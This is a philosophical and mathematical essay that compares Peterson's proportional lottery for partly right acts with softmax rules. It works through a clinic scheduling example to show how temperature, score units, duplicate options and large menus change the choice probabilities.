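# Scale dependence and the choice of temperature in softmax rules for moral choice

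## Choosing by chance among acts that are partly right

A softmax rule is a way of choosing at random among acts that are each scored by how good they are. Every act has some chance of being chosen, and that chance rises exponentially with its score. Another number, the temperature, sets how strongly the choice favors the best act. Physicists call the formula the Boltzmann distribution, and economists call it the logit rule. Engineers use it in machine learning, for instance to pick the next word of a language model's output.

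Most of those uses have little to do with ethics, but the numbers can also be moral scores for acts such as breaking a promise or leaving a patient to wait. An agent who follows a softmax rule will sometimes do an act that scores worse than another she could have done. How often she does so depends on the temperature and on the unit used for the scores. The philosopher Martin Peterson offers one reason to settle a moral choice by lottery. He argues that many acts are partly right and partly wrong, and that a conscientious agent who faces such acts should randomise among them.

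### A clinic with two objectives

In an invented example, a clinic's scheduling system has a menu of three acts. Act A gives the early slots to the patients who would gain most from them, but breaks appointments promised to others. Act B moves some appointments and keeps most. Act C keeps every appointment and forgoes the gain.

The clinic scores each act on two objectives, welfare and promise-keeping. The welfare score is the number of healthy years that patients gain compared with the existing timetable. The staff devised the promise-keeping scale themselves, and it runs from 0 for breaking all the appointments at issue to 3 for keeping them all.

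| Act | Welfare (healthy years) | Promise-keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

No act comes first on both objectives. B is the compromise, second on each.

### Rightness in degrees

According to most moral theories, one or more of these acts are right and the rest are wrong. Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), calls this the binary theory, on which any act that has a moral status is either right or wrong. He instead defends the "gradualist hypothesis" that our moral language contains, and should contain, concepts such as "somewhat right" and "almost entirely right", and that some of the things people do fit those concepts.

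Gradualism holds that right and wrong, the concepts we use to say what people should do, come in degrees. Differences in seriousness don't support this claim, since murder is more seriously wrong than speeding but both are simply wrong. Degrees of goodness don't support it either. *The Magic Flute* is partly good and partly bad because it has great music and a weak libretto, and a defender of the binary theory can agree.

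An earlier version of the view appeared in Peterson's *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013). Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, break it into separate claims. An act's moral status depends on several irreducible aspects of its consequences, such as wellbeing, equality and risk. ("Aspect" is the book's word for what the clinic calls an objective.) No precise exchange rate holds between all the aspects, so nobody can rank all consequences from best to worst. Rightness also comes in degrees. The book gives the example of choosing whether to give Alice 100 units of wellbeing and Bob 50, or to give them 60 each. The first option yields more total wellbeing and the second divides it equally, so on Peterson's view each is somewhat right and somewhat wrong.

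The last claim does not follow from the other two. Someone could accept that there are several aspects with no exchange rate between them and still count an act as right exactly when no alternative beats it on most aspects. Peterson considers and rejects this rule. It also doesn't help in the clinic case, because no act there beats another on both objectives, so all three count as right.

His main argument for degrees concerns what he calls deontic leaps. If the clinic's manager concludes simply that A is right, she leaps over the broken promises, which still count against A. In football, the losing team's goal in a 3–1 defeat makes no difference to who won, but he thinks a verdict in ethics has to reflect every reason. The 2023 book calls such reasons "verdictive", meaning that they bear on the verdict whatever other reasons are present. For example, Sartre's young man must either join the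 French Resistance or look after his mother, and even if one choice produces more value, the reasons for the other do not weaken.

The book also reports surveys in which large majorities called certain acts both right and wrong to some degree. These surveys are decent evidence about how people use the words, but much weaker evidence that the acts themselves are partly right and partly wrong, and Peterson treats the two as separate claims.

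Andrić and Tanyi are not persuaded by the leaps. They argue that a binary theorist can say that A is right as far as welfare goes and wrong as far as promises go. These judgements remain part of her analysis after she has reached an overall verdict, so the verdict need not repeat them. They add that verdictive reasons do not change this. This seems a good reply about the wording of verdicts, but it leaves open whether the conflict should affect what the agent does, and the case for a lottery depends on that.

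Others doubt that rightness comes in degrees at all. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, cites Carlson's *Peterson's gradualist hypothesis* (2025) for independent reasons to doubt that gradualism is true, or even coherent. If those reasons hold, Seidel notes, a mixed theory that requires degrees of rightness fails too. Peterson published a reply to his critics the same year, *The dutilitarian compromise and degrees of rightness*; "dutilitarian" is his word for a theory in which both consequences and duties make acts right.

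Seidel has some sympathy with the wish for finer moral assessments. He points out that philosophers have other ways to make them, such as judging how blameworthy a person is separately from whether the act was wrong. He suggests trying those before revising the concepts of right and wrong.

### Five criteria and one lottery

Grant for the moment that acts can be partly right. What should a conscientious agent do when every act on the menu is like that? Peterson discusses five criteria:

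- Maximising: do an act that is at least as right as every alternative.
- Liberal: any act will do, so long as it is not entirely wrong.
- Threshold: any act will do, so long as it is not more wrong than right.
- Gappy: when an act is neither simply right nor simply wrong, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is rational to do it.
- Probabilistic: it is rational to do a partly right act if and only if the agent picks it at random, with a probability that reflects how right it is.

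Suppose A and C are each half right and B is two-thirds right. The maximising criterion selects B every time. The liberal and threshold criteria allow all three acts and give no further guidance. The gappy criterion gives no guidance. Under the probabilistic criterion, which Peterson favours, the system should do B most often and A and C some of the time.

With two acts that are right to degrees 0.6 and 0.4 the probabilities are obvious. The clinic's degrees add up to more than 1, so "reflects" needs a formula, and the 2013 book has one. Andrić and Tanyi report it as follows. For each aspect, multiply the degree to which the act is right in that respect by the strength of the aspect. Add up the products. The sum is the act's moral force, and the agent should choose each act with a probability directly proportional to its moral force. In symbols, with d for degree and s for strength:

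F(i) = d(i,1)·s(1) + d(i,2)·s(2) + …

P(i) = F(i) / (sum of F(j) over the menu)

The second line is an instance of a proportional rule, which gives each act a probability proportional to its score without exponentiating anything.

Applying this to the clinic requires a degree of rightness for each act on each objective. A simple measure divides the act's score by the best score available. (Read literally, one sentence in John Stuart Mill gives the same measure, since it implies that an act producing half as much happiness as the best alternative is half right. Peterson thinks that Mill's wording was a slip.) On this measure, A is right to degree 1 on welfare and 0 on promise-keeping, C is the reverse, and B is right to degree 2/3 on both. If both objectives have strength 1, the moral forces are 1, 4/3 and 1, and the system does A, B and C with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. If welfare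 has strength 2, the forces become 2, 2 and 1, so the compromise B is now only as likely as A, at 40 per cent each, and C falls to 20 per cent.

The strengths therefore matter a good deal, and it is hard to see where they come from. A strength of 2 for welfare against 1 for promises looks much like an exchange rate, which was not supposed to exist between all aspects. Andrić and Tanyi remark that it is unclear how aggregation is possible at all on Peterson's assumptions. They also note that the inputs to moral force are judgements about single aspects, which a binary theorist accepts too. She could run the same lottery without believing that anything is partly right overall. The lottery therefore does not depend on degrees of overall rightness and needs a justification of its own.

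### What the lottery is for

Thomas Schmidt argues that a theory can adequately represent a moral conflict without degrees of rightness. He would keep the binary verdict and mention the conflicting aspects alongside it. Once the agent has taken those aspects into account in reaching the verdict, she does not have to consider them again when she decides how to act. Schmidt is arguing against degrees of rightness, but if he is right about this, there also seems to be little reason to use a lottery, because the verdict already takes the losing considerations into account.

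Peterson replied in 2016 that, under Schmidt's proposal, a conflict between objectives makes no practical difference. Schmidt's agent does the right act with the same confidence whether she faces the clinic's real menu or one on which some act gets top scores on both objectives. Peterson finds this implausible and draws a parallel with belief. It would be odd for someone who fully believes that it will stay dry to take an umbrella, and if she takes one anyway, she probably has some doubt. Partial rightness should likewise affect what an agent does, and Peterson's agent reflects each aspect in her choice by randomising over every act that is right to some degree.

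Campbell Brown objected instead that randomising is not the same as distributing. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced can believe a claim to degree one half. Tossing a coin and then fully believing whatever it favours is different, and sillier. When she has to act, though, only the coin toss is available. Peterson replies with an example of two campus canteens, each better than the other in some respect. Over 200 lunches a year, a person can visit each about 100 times. For a single day, he counts the deliberation as part of the act, so her action is spread over both canteens in the sense that she has a one-half probability of going to each until she walks through a door.

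The answer for the single day is strained, because a patient whose appointment the clinic breaks on Tuesday has no reason to care that the system was undecided on Monday night. The answer for the long run is more plausible, since over a hundred days the clinic would put welfare first on about thirty and promises first on another thirty. But on average the 30/40/30 lottery yields 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.7 on welfare and, by symmetry, 1.7 on promise-keeping. Doing B every day yields 2 on both, so the steady compromise serves each objective better than the lottery that was meant to give both their due.

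This depends on how good the compromise is. If B scored only 1 on each objective, the same procedure would choose A, B and C with probabilities of 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent. The lottery would then average about 1.4 on each objective, which is better than doing B every day. Alternating between A and C would do better still, averaging 1.5 on each objective without any randomness.

When acts are judged by a single score, any lottery that sometimes selects a lower-scoring act has a lower average score than always choosing the best. Peterson looks for the advantages of randomising in sequences of choices. Suppose that saving a child by using one person as a means is right to degree 0.99, and saving a child by using two is right to degree 0.98, but the second act puts the agent in a position to save more children later. A maximiser chooses the first act and misses the later rescues. An obvious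 reply is that the later rescues should have counted toward the rightness of the second act from the start, in which case the maximiser would have chosen it.

Law is the one domain to which Peterson does not extend the lottery. When the law leaves a case indeterminate, judges should follow precedent where there is one, because like cases deserve like treatment. It is not obvious why a clinic should be exempt from this requirement, since two patients in the same position, a week apart, could fare differently because of a draw.

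Wanting to honour every objective is therefore a weak reason to randomise, at least when a decent compromise is available, and a defender of randomising may want a different one. This does not show that a moral agent should never randomise.

### The softmax rule and its temperature

Anyone who does want to choose by chance still has to pick a formula, and proportionality is only one candidate. The softmax rule starts from a score u for each act. Divide every score by a positive number T, the temperature, raise e (about 2.718) to each result, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

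P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / (sum of exp(u(j)/T) over the menu)

Take the clinic's welfare scores alone, 3, 2 and 0, with T = 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and their sum is 28.5. A therefore gets about 70.5 per cent, B 25.9 and C 3.5. Other temperatures give other lotteries from the same scores:

| Act (welfare score) | Proportional rule | Softmax, T = 0.5 | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 5 |
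| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (3) | 60% | 87.9% | 70.5% | 42.2% |
| B (2) | 40% | 11.9% | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| C (0) | 0% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 23.2% |

As T approaches zero, the rule gets closer to maximising, and as T grows, the probability of each of the three acts approaches one third. Promise-keeping scores produce the same table with A and C swapped.

The odds of choosing act i over act k are exp((u(i) − u(k))/T), so they depend only on the difference between the two scores, measured against T. The temperature is the difference in score at which the better act becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. In the welfare column, T = 1 means one healthy year. If the clinic began to count in months and left T at 1, T would mean one healthy month, and the probabilities of the acts would change.

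To compare softmax with moral force, suppose the clinic adds its two columns, which gives totals of 3, 4 and 3. The proportional rule then yields 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the same as Peterson's procedure with equal strengths. Softmax at T = 1 yields 21.2, 57.6 and 21.2 per cent. At T = 0.5, B's share rises to about 79 per cent, and at T = 5 it falls to about 38. Peterson's procedure has no parameter like T. The strengths weight the aspects relative to each other, but doubling all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they cannot make the agent more or less decisive.

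The two formulas also treat entirely wrong acts differently. An act that scored 0 on both objectives would have no moral force, so the proportional rule would never select it. Softmax gives every act a positive probability, and at T = 1 it would select this one about once in a hundred draws. That is hard to reconcile with the idea behind Peterson's lottery, in which the agent randomises only among acts that are right to some degree.

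### What kind of number a score is

A formula can use only the information in the scores. Measurement theorists classify scales by their permitted transformations, the changes to the numbers that neither lose nor add information.

| Scale | What carries information | Permitted transformations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | The order of the scores | Any change that preserves the order |
| Interval | The order, and ratios of differences | Multiply all scores by one positive constant, and add any constant to all of them |
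| Ratio | All of that, and ratios of the scores themselves | Multiply all scores by one positive constant |

A league table is ordinal. Calendar years form an interval scale. The gap from 1900 to 2000 is twice the gap from 1950 to 2000, but the year 2000 is not meaningfully twice the year 1000, because the starting point is a convention. Length is a ratio scale because its zero is real and only its unit is arbitrary.

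The clinic's healthy years seem to form a ratio scale, provided everyone agrees that zero means no gain over the existing timetable. The scale for promise-keeping is harder to determine. If the staff can defend the claim that B gets two thirds of the way from breaking every appointment to keeping them all, they have at least an interval scale. If they know only that C beats B and B beats A, the scale is ordinal, and they could have given B a score of 2.9 or 0.1 instead of 2. Applying softmax to the promise-keeping scores at T = 1 gives B a 46 per cent chance with a score of 2.9 and 5 per cent with 0.1. The proportional rule's results vary about as much, from 49 per cent to 3. An ordinal score cannot support either formula, because the probabilities then depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

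Adding healthy years to points of promise-keeping, which gives the totals of 3, 4 and 3, treats the two objectives as commensurable, meaning that the size of a difference on one can be compared with the size of a difference on the other. Neither column requires this assumption on its own. The staff chose 3 as the top of their promise scale. If they had chosen 30, the totals would be 3, 22 and 30, and C would score higher than the compromise, although nothing would change for any patient.

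## What shifting and rescaling the scores does to the probabilities

The clinic's welfare scores of 3, 2 and 0 depend on a choice of unit and starting point. The staff count in healthy years, starting from the existing timetable. A different unit, such as months, would multiply every score by the same positive number, which is a rescaling. A different starting point would add the same number to every score, which is a shift. Neither change makes any difference to a patient, but a rescaling changes only the softmax probabilities, and a shift changes only those given by the proportional rule.

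The welfare column on its own is enough to show this. (Changing the unit of one objective and not the others causes further trouble once the clinic combines them.)

### The odds between two acts

The odds of act i over act k are the probability of i divided by the probability of k. Write Z for the sum of exponentials at the bottom of the softmax formula. Z is the same for both acts, so it cancels and leaves the odds formula given earlier:

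P(i)/P(k) = [exp(u(i)/T) / Z] / [exp(u(k)/T) / Z] = exp((u(i) − u(k))/T)

Equal increases in the score difference between two options multiply the odds by equal factors. At T = 1, the odds are e¹ (about 2.7) for A over B, e² (about 7.4) for B over C, and e³ (about 20) for A over C.

In *The softmax function*, a tutorial for researchers who build models of choice, Franke and Degen treat this dependence on differences as the source of most of the function's other properties, because the odds of each act against one reference act determine the whole lottery. With two acts, the formula reduces to an S-shaped curve, P(i) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is act i's score minus the other act's. At T = 1, a lead of one healthy year gives the better act a 73 per cent chance, and three years gives it 95 per cent.

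### Softmax under a shift and under a rescaling

If the staff add a constant c to every score, the difference between any two scores stays the same, because (u(i) + c) − (u(k) + c) = u(i) − u(k). Scores of 103, 102 and 100 therefore produce exactly the same lottery as 3, 2 and 0. Programmers rely on this to avoid numbers too large for the computer to store. They subtract the largest score from every score before exponentiating, so that no exponential exceeds 1.

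Now suppose that they multiply every score by a positive number a. The odds become

exp(a·(u(i) − u(k))/T) = [exp((u(i) − u(k))/T)]^a

so a rescaling by a raises all the odds to the power a. Acts with equal scores have odds of 1 and stay level, but all other odds move. The table keeps T at the bare number 1.

| Welfare scores | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 0 (years) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
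| 103, 102, 100 (years, shifted) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
| 30, 20, 0 (tenths of a year) | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | about 22,000 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0 (decades) | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% | 1.1 |

A system that measures healthy time in decades would choose act C, which gains nobody any healthy time, about 280 times in a thousand decisions. If it measured in years, it would choose C about 35 times in a thousand, and if it measured in tenths of a year, almost never. The average gain per decision would be about 1.8 healthy years when measuring in decades, 2.6 in years and 3 in tenths of a year.

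Multiplying the scores by a number above 1 always makes the best act more likely and the worst act less likely. The probability of the act in between can rise or fall. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows that as the temperature falls (which has the same effect as scaling the scores up), an act gains probability as long as its score is above the lottery's current average. At very high temperatures the clinic's lottery averages 1.67 healthy years. B scores 2, so its probability rises at first, reaching a maximum of 34.6 per cent at a temperature of about 4.3, where the average reaches 2. Below that temperature B loses probability to A.

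### The proportional rule and its zero

Under the proportional rule, the odds of act i over act k are u(i)/u(k). Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves these odds unchanged, so the clinic gets 60, 40 and 0 per cent whether it counts in months, years or decades. The probabilities do change if the same amount is added to every score. Suppose the patients can expect ten healthy years between them under the existing timetable, and the staff switch from recording the gain in healthy years to recording the total. The scores become 13, 12 and 10, and the probabilities become 37.1, 34.3 and 28.6 per cent, so C's probability rises from zero to more than a quarter.

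Other starting points give impossible probabilities under this rule. If the staff measured every act against B, the scores would be 1, 0 and −2, which add up to −1. The formula would then give A a probability of −100 per cent and C a probability of 200 per cent. Softmax gives the same probabilities for all these starting points.

The proportional rule therefore needs scores with a non-arbitrary zero, but that isn't enough. Gains over the timetable and total healthy years both have one, since zero means no gain on the first scale and no healthy time on the second, yet they lead to quite different lotteries. The clinic also has to decide at which point an act should have no chance of being done. This is a moral judgement, which can't be derived from measurement theory.

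The shifted proportional probabilities, 37.1, 34.3 and 28.6 per cent, are close to the softmax probabilities for decades, 37.8, 34.2 and 28.0. This is because 1 + u/c is close to exp(u/c) when c is large compared with the scores, so adding c to every score under the proportional rule has almost the same effect as running softmax at a temperature of c. With c = 100, the two lotteries agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Peterson's rule has no temperature parameter, but anyone free to choose the zero of the scale can bring its probabilities as close to equal as they like.

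### How a logarithm turns one rule into the other

Suppose the staff replace each welfare score with its natural logarithm and then apply softmax. The exponential undoes the logarithm:

exp(ln(u)/T) = u^(1/T)

At T = 1, applying softmax to the logarithms of the scores gives the proportional rule. The logarithms of 3 and 2 are about 1.10 and 0.69, and softmax turns them into 60 and 40 per cent. Zero has no logarithm, but as a score approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit and the act's probability goes to zero, which is what the proportional rule gives C. At T = 0.5, applying softmax to the logarithms is the same as squaring the scores before taking proportions, so A and B get 69 and 31 per cent. Conversely, applying the proportional rule to exp(u/T) gives softmax.

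This also explains why each rule is unaffected by the change that alters the other. Multiplying every score by a positive constant a adds ln(a) to its logarithm, so changing the unit of the original scores shifts all the logarithms equally, which doesn't affect softmax.

Taking logarithms of the scores preserves their order, so a clinic that always did the best act would make the same choices. But this transformation is not permitted on an interval or a ratio scale, because it changes the relative size of differences. The step from one healthy year to two equals the step from two to three, but in natural logarithms the first step is 0.69 and the second is 0.41. Anyone who randomises has to decide whether the odds should depend on differences in years or in their logarithms.

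If two acts gain 300 and 200 healthy years, the proportional rule chooses between them 60 to 40, as it does for gains of 3 and 2. Softmax with a temperature of one year would practically never choose the worse act. If the gains are 0.03 and 0.02 of a year, about eleven days against seven, the proportional rule still gives 60 to 40, while softmax gives 50.2 to 49.8. The odds depend on the ratio of the gains under the proportional rule and on their difference under softmax. Softmax looks better here, at least to anyone who thinks that a lottery with a hundred healthy years at stake needs more justification than one with a few days at stake.

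### Luce's choice axiom

Both rules belong to a family that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He started from a condition on choice probabilities, now known as Luce's choice axiom, without assuming any scores. Suppose S is a set of some of the acts on a menu. According to the axiom, the probability of choosing a particular act in S from the whole menu equals the probability of choosing some act in S, multiplied by the probability of choosing that particular act when only S is available. In the clinic example, softmax at T = 1 chooses A or B with probability 0.965. If those were the only two acts, it would choose A with probability 0.731. The product, 0.705, is A's probability on the full menu.

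It follows that the odds between two acts are the same on every menu that contains both. This is independence from other options, and it holds for the proportional rule too, provided the scores themselves stay put. If no act has zero probability, it also follows that each act has a positive number attached to it, its strength, such that

P(i) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over the menu)

Decision Science News calls this the ratio rule. If a reference act has strength 1, every other act's strength equals its odds against the reference act. The clinic's strengths are 2.72, 1 and 0.135 with B as the reference, and 20.1, 7.39 and 1 with C. The second set is 7.39 times the first, and both produce the same lottery.

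Luce's strengths therefore form a ratio scale. Narens and Luce (1986) describe such a measurement as unique once someone has chosen a unit, which here means choosing a reference act. The strengths also have a true zero, since an act with zero strength would have no chance of being chosen.

The axiom alone does not connect strengths with previously measured scores. As Helzner points out, it yields only the ratio form, and softmax needs the further assumption that strength is exponential in score. The proportional rule instead uses the score itself as the strength. Economists can often ignore this difference. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (2024) treats Luce's rule and the multinomial logit model, the economists' version of softmax, as equivalent. That makes sense for a researcher who infers scores from observed choices, because any set of positive strengths can be written as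 exponentials. But the clinic starts with healthy years and calculates probabilities from them, so its results depend on how it converts scores into strengths.

Luce's result also shows that softmax requires u/T, the score divided by the temperature, to be on a scale with a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero. Under softmax, u/T is the logarithm of a strength. The probabilities stay the same only when all the strengths are multiplied by the same constant, which adds a constant to every u/T. Interval and ratio scales, the two types usually proposed for moral scores, do not fit because both leave the unit arbitrary.

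(A score of zero, like C's under the proportional rule, falls outside the simplest version of Luce's theory, in which every strength is positive. Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, connects a growing literature on such cases with a less familiar theorem in Luce's own book.)

### Stating the temperature in a unit

An obvious objection to the table of tenths and decades is that its comparison is unfair, because it changes the unit of the scores but leaves the temperature at 1, as if the temperature had no unit.

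The Boltzmann distribution in physics avoids this problem because its exponent is a pure number. The exponent is an energy divided by the product of the temperature and a constant that converts kelvins into units of energy, so its value is the same whether energy is measured in joules or calories. Dimensional analysis, the practice of checking that an equation treats its units consistently, requires every exponent to be a pure number. The exponential of x is the sum 1 + x + x²/2 + …, and if x were three years, the sum would add a pure number, years and square years, which is meaningless. So a welfare score in healthy years must be divided by a temperature in healthy years before it goes into the formula.

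Suppose, then, that the clinic's temperature is one healthy year. In months it is 12, and in decades it is 0.1.

| Unit | Scores of A, B, C | Probabilities with T left at 1 | T equal to one healthy year | Probabilities with that T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decades | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 37.8%, 34.2%, 28.0% | 0.1 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| Years | 3, 2, 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | 1 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
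| Months | 36, 24, 0 | over 99.99%, almost 0, almost 0 | 12 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |

Franke and Degen use a parameter equal to 1 divided by the temperature. They prove that, in general, multiplying every score by a and dividing this parameter by a leaves the probabilities unchanged. Helzner proves the same for utilities and concludes that, unless the scale of utility is fixed, someone who only observes choices cannot distinguish a decisive agent with small utilities from an indecisive one with large utilities. *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* (2026) compares this with the free constant in Luce's strengths.

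The problem is therefore in writing "T = 1" without a unit, not in softmax. The base e is a similar convention. A clinic that used powers of 2 and kept T = 1 without a unit would get probabilities of 61.5, 30.8 and 7.7 per cent from the scores in years. Franke and Degen show that changing the base is also equivalent to changing the temperature. When two acts' scores differ by T, the better act is twice as likely as the worse one with base 2, and about 2.7 times as likely with base e. A temperature of one healthy year with base e is equivalent to about 8.3 healthy months with base 2.

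The reply also applies to invented scales. On the staff's promise-keeping scale, a temperature of one point is a third of the full range. If they rescale the scores so that the top is 30 instead of 3, that temperature becomes ten points and the lottery stays the same. T must be stated relative to a difference in scores that people can identify, and it matters little whether the unit has a name. An ordinal scale has no such difference, so no way of stating the temperature will make softmax work there.

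Whether T can be set to 1 by default depends on what the scores mean. Franke and Degen distinguish two kinds of model. In the first, such as a neural network that sorts pictures, the scores have no meaning of their own. Training adjusts them until the probabilities come out right, so fixing T at 1 does not limit the model, and if T and the scores were both free, the data could not determine both. In the second kind, the scores mean something independently of the probabilities, and T has to be chosen to fit that meaning. A moral score in healthy years belongs to the second kind because the staff measured it before anyone thought of a lottery, so the usual reason for setting T to 1 does not apply.

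### How large a difference should count as large?

A temperature of one healthy decade also has a unit, and it can be converted to other units just as consistently as a temperature of one healthy year. Yet the clinic does act C 28 per cent of the time at the first temperature and 3.5 per cent of the time at the second. Dimensional analysis guarantees that the clinic gets the same probabilities in months as in years, but it can't determine which probabilities the clinic should want.

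Franke and Degen face the same limit when they interpret a fitted parameter. In their example, a value of 5 makes the better of two options about 150 times as likely as the other when their scores differ by one unit. They write that whether 5 is large depends on whether one unit is a large difference in the application. For the clinic, one healthy year could be a large difference for a single patient or a very small one across a thousand patients.

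They also offer a way to describe a temperature without using a unit, by measuring how far the lottery's average score has moved from that of purely random choice (0) towards that of always doing the best act (1). In the clinic, random choice averages 1.67 and the best act scores 3. A temperature of one year gets about 73 per cent of the way, and a temperature of one decade about 11 per cent. These percentages are easier to grasp than the temperature itself, but they apply only to a particular menu. Franke and Degen compare an agent whose options score 0, 1 and 1 with another whose options score 0, 0.5 and 1. To average 0.75, the first needs a temperature of about 2.5 and the second 0.6.

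Helzner's solution is to fix the scale of utility by convention. The study, which measures how closely a decision maker such as a language model follows the rule of maximising expected utility, gives the worst possible consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Every temperature is then expressed as a fraction of the full range. If the clinic took A and C as its best and worst cases, its scores would become 1, 0.67 and 0, and a temperature of 1 would produce a lottery of about 48, 34 and 18 per cent. That temperature equals three healthy years on the original scale.

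This is reasonable for a measuring instrument, and Helzner is careful about its limits. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox warned in 2011 that such parameters are not comparable across contexts unless the scale of utility is normalised for each one. Every problem in Helzner's study uses the same set of consequences, so one normalisation works for all of them, and Helzner compares decision makers only within one design.

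The convention is harder to defend as a rule for moral choice. It makes a temperature of 1 well defined, but it doesn't show that the distance between the best and worst cases gives the right amount of randomness. The probabilities also depend on how those cases are chosen. If the clinic takes them from each day's menu, the probabilities are the same on a day when the acts gain 0.03, 0.02 and 0 healthy years as on a day when they gain 3, 2 and 0. The system is then as likely to choose a worse act when years are at stake as when days are. A new act can also change the odds between existing ones. Adding an act that gains six healthy years to the second menu doubles the range and lowers the odds of A over B from 1.40 to 1.18, although neither A nor B has changed.

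## What adding, duplicating or grouping options does to the probabilities

If the clinic fixes its temperature in units of score instead of tying it to the range of scores on the menu, adding an act no longer changes the odds of A over B. It still lowers the probabilities of both, because every act gets some of the total probability. A temperature that suits a menu of three acts can therefore be much too high for a menu of a thousand. The probabilities also depend on how finely the staff distinguish between acts.

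The examples below use the clinic's combined scores, 3 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. At T = 1 these give probabilities of 21.2, 57.6 and 21.2 per cent.

### One act under two descriptions

Suppose the clinic can tell patients about broken appointments by letter or by telephone, and the choice between them makes no moral difference. Someone enters "A by letter" and "A by telephone" as separate acts, each with a score of 3. Softmax gives each version 17.5 per cent, B 47.5 and C 17.5, so the total probability of A rises from 21.2 to 35.0 per cent. Adding a third version, by email, raises A to 44.7 per cent and lowers B to 40.5, making A more likely than B.

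In general, k descriptions of an act multiply its odds against every other act by k. The effect is the same as adding T·ln(k) to its score, since

k·exp(u/T) = exp((u + T·ln(k))/T)

Listing an act under a second description has the same effect as adding 0.69 points to its score at T = 1, or nearly 3.5 points at T = 5. Lowering the temperature makes this bonus smaller in points, but it doesn't reduce the advantage over acts with the same score, because a second description doubles an act's odds over any other act at every temperature.

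Duplicating every act the same number of times leaves each act's total probability unchanged, because the same factor multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula. Describing all acts in equal detail doesn't guarantee this, because some acts divide into more versions than others. The clinic can notify people by letter or telephone under A and B, but under C it keeps every appointment and has nobody to notify. With two versions each of A and B, the probability of C drops from 21.2 to 11.9 per cent, so the clinic would keep all its promises less often just because there are two ways to notify people when it breaks them.

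The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, to which he added a second version of the symphony under another conductor. Transport researchers usually use buses instead, as Bierlaire does for his students in *Nested logit*. A car and a bus take equally long and travellers care only about time, so each gets half the trips. If the analyst lists red buses and blue buses separately, a softmax rule gives each of the three options a third. The share of trips by bus then rises to two thirds, even though travellers don't care about the colour of the bus.

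Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, call this the duplicates problem. They imagine someone who chooses a bus over a train 60 per cent of the time, whatever the color of the bus. Offered the train and buses in three colors, she might take each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. Any rule that satisfies Luce's axiom must keep the 60:40 odds between each bus and the train, so it gives the train only 2/11, about 18 per cent.

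Real people behave more like the traveller in that example than like Luce's rule. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked online participants to choose a route around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there and equally short. Softmax predicts that the left route's share will fall to 23 per cent, but it fell only to 41 per cent. That is good evidence against softmax as a forecast of human choices, though the second group had only 37 people. It doesn't settle how a clinic ought to choose, but nobody seems to have a moral reason for wanting the probabilities to depend on the number of descriptions.

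### Deciding what counts as a duplicate

Gul and colleagues repair Luce's rule by having the agent first draw an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then draw one of the options that have it. If being a bus has value 3 and being a train has value 2, their rule gives the buses a total of 60 per cent, however many colors of bus there are. In the clinic example, the same idea would give A its original 21.2 per cent, split between letter and telephone.

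Grouping options requires deciding which attributes matter. Gul and colleagues hold that this is subjective and that an observer must infer it from behavior. To a traveller who cares about color, for example, a red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates. Inferring this from behavior works for a theory of consumers, whose choices we can observe. But a moral rule is supposed to tell the agent what to choose, so no earlier behavior could reveal the right grouping, and the clinic has to decide for itself which differences between acts are morally relevant.

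The case of letters and telephones is easy. Suppose instead that the clinic can carry out act A by breaking its promises to either the Monday patients or the Tuesday patients, with the same scores either way. The patients would certainly call these different acts. Yet it would be odd for the clinic to become more likely to break promises because it had made them to more people. A sensible rule would first settle how likely the clinic is to break promises, then divide that probability fairly between the two groups.

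The same thing happens when a machine generates the options. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a total of about 91 per cent and the one distinct reply about 9 per cent. Pitis, who otherwise defends the softmax rule, treats this as the main reason not to use it where options resemble one another.

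### A thousand bad acts

Duplicates are harmful because they add up, and so do bad acts, even when no two of them are alike. Suppose there is one best act and N others, each scoring D points less. The best act contributes 1 to the sum of exponentials, once everything is measured against its score, and each of the others contributes exp(−D/T). So

P(best) = 1/(1 + N·exp(−D/T))

A scheduling system can easily face such a menu, since seven patients can fill seven slots in 5,040 different orders. Suppose a thousand timetables each deprive patients of one healthy year in total and break every promise at issue. Each has a combined score of −1, five points below B. At T = 1, B is about 148 times as likely as any one of them, so adding just one would do little harm. Adding all thousand reduces B's probability to about 13 per cent (12 if A and C are on the menu too). The system would then usually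 choose a timetable that is worse than all three of the original acts.

| Number of acts 5 points below the best | Probability of the best act at T = 1 | Highest T that keeps the bad acts at 1% in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.3% | 1.09 |
| 10 | 93.7% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 59.7% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 0.43 |
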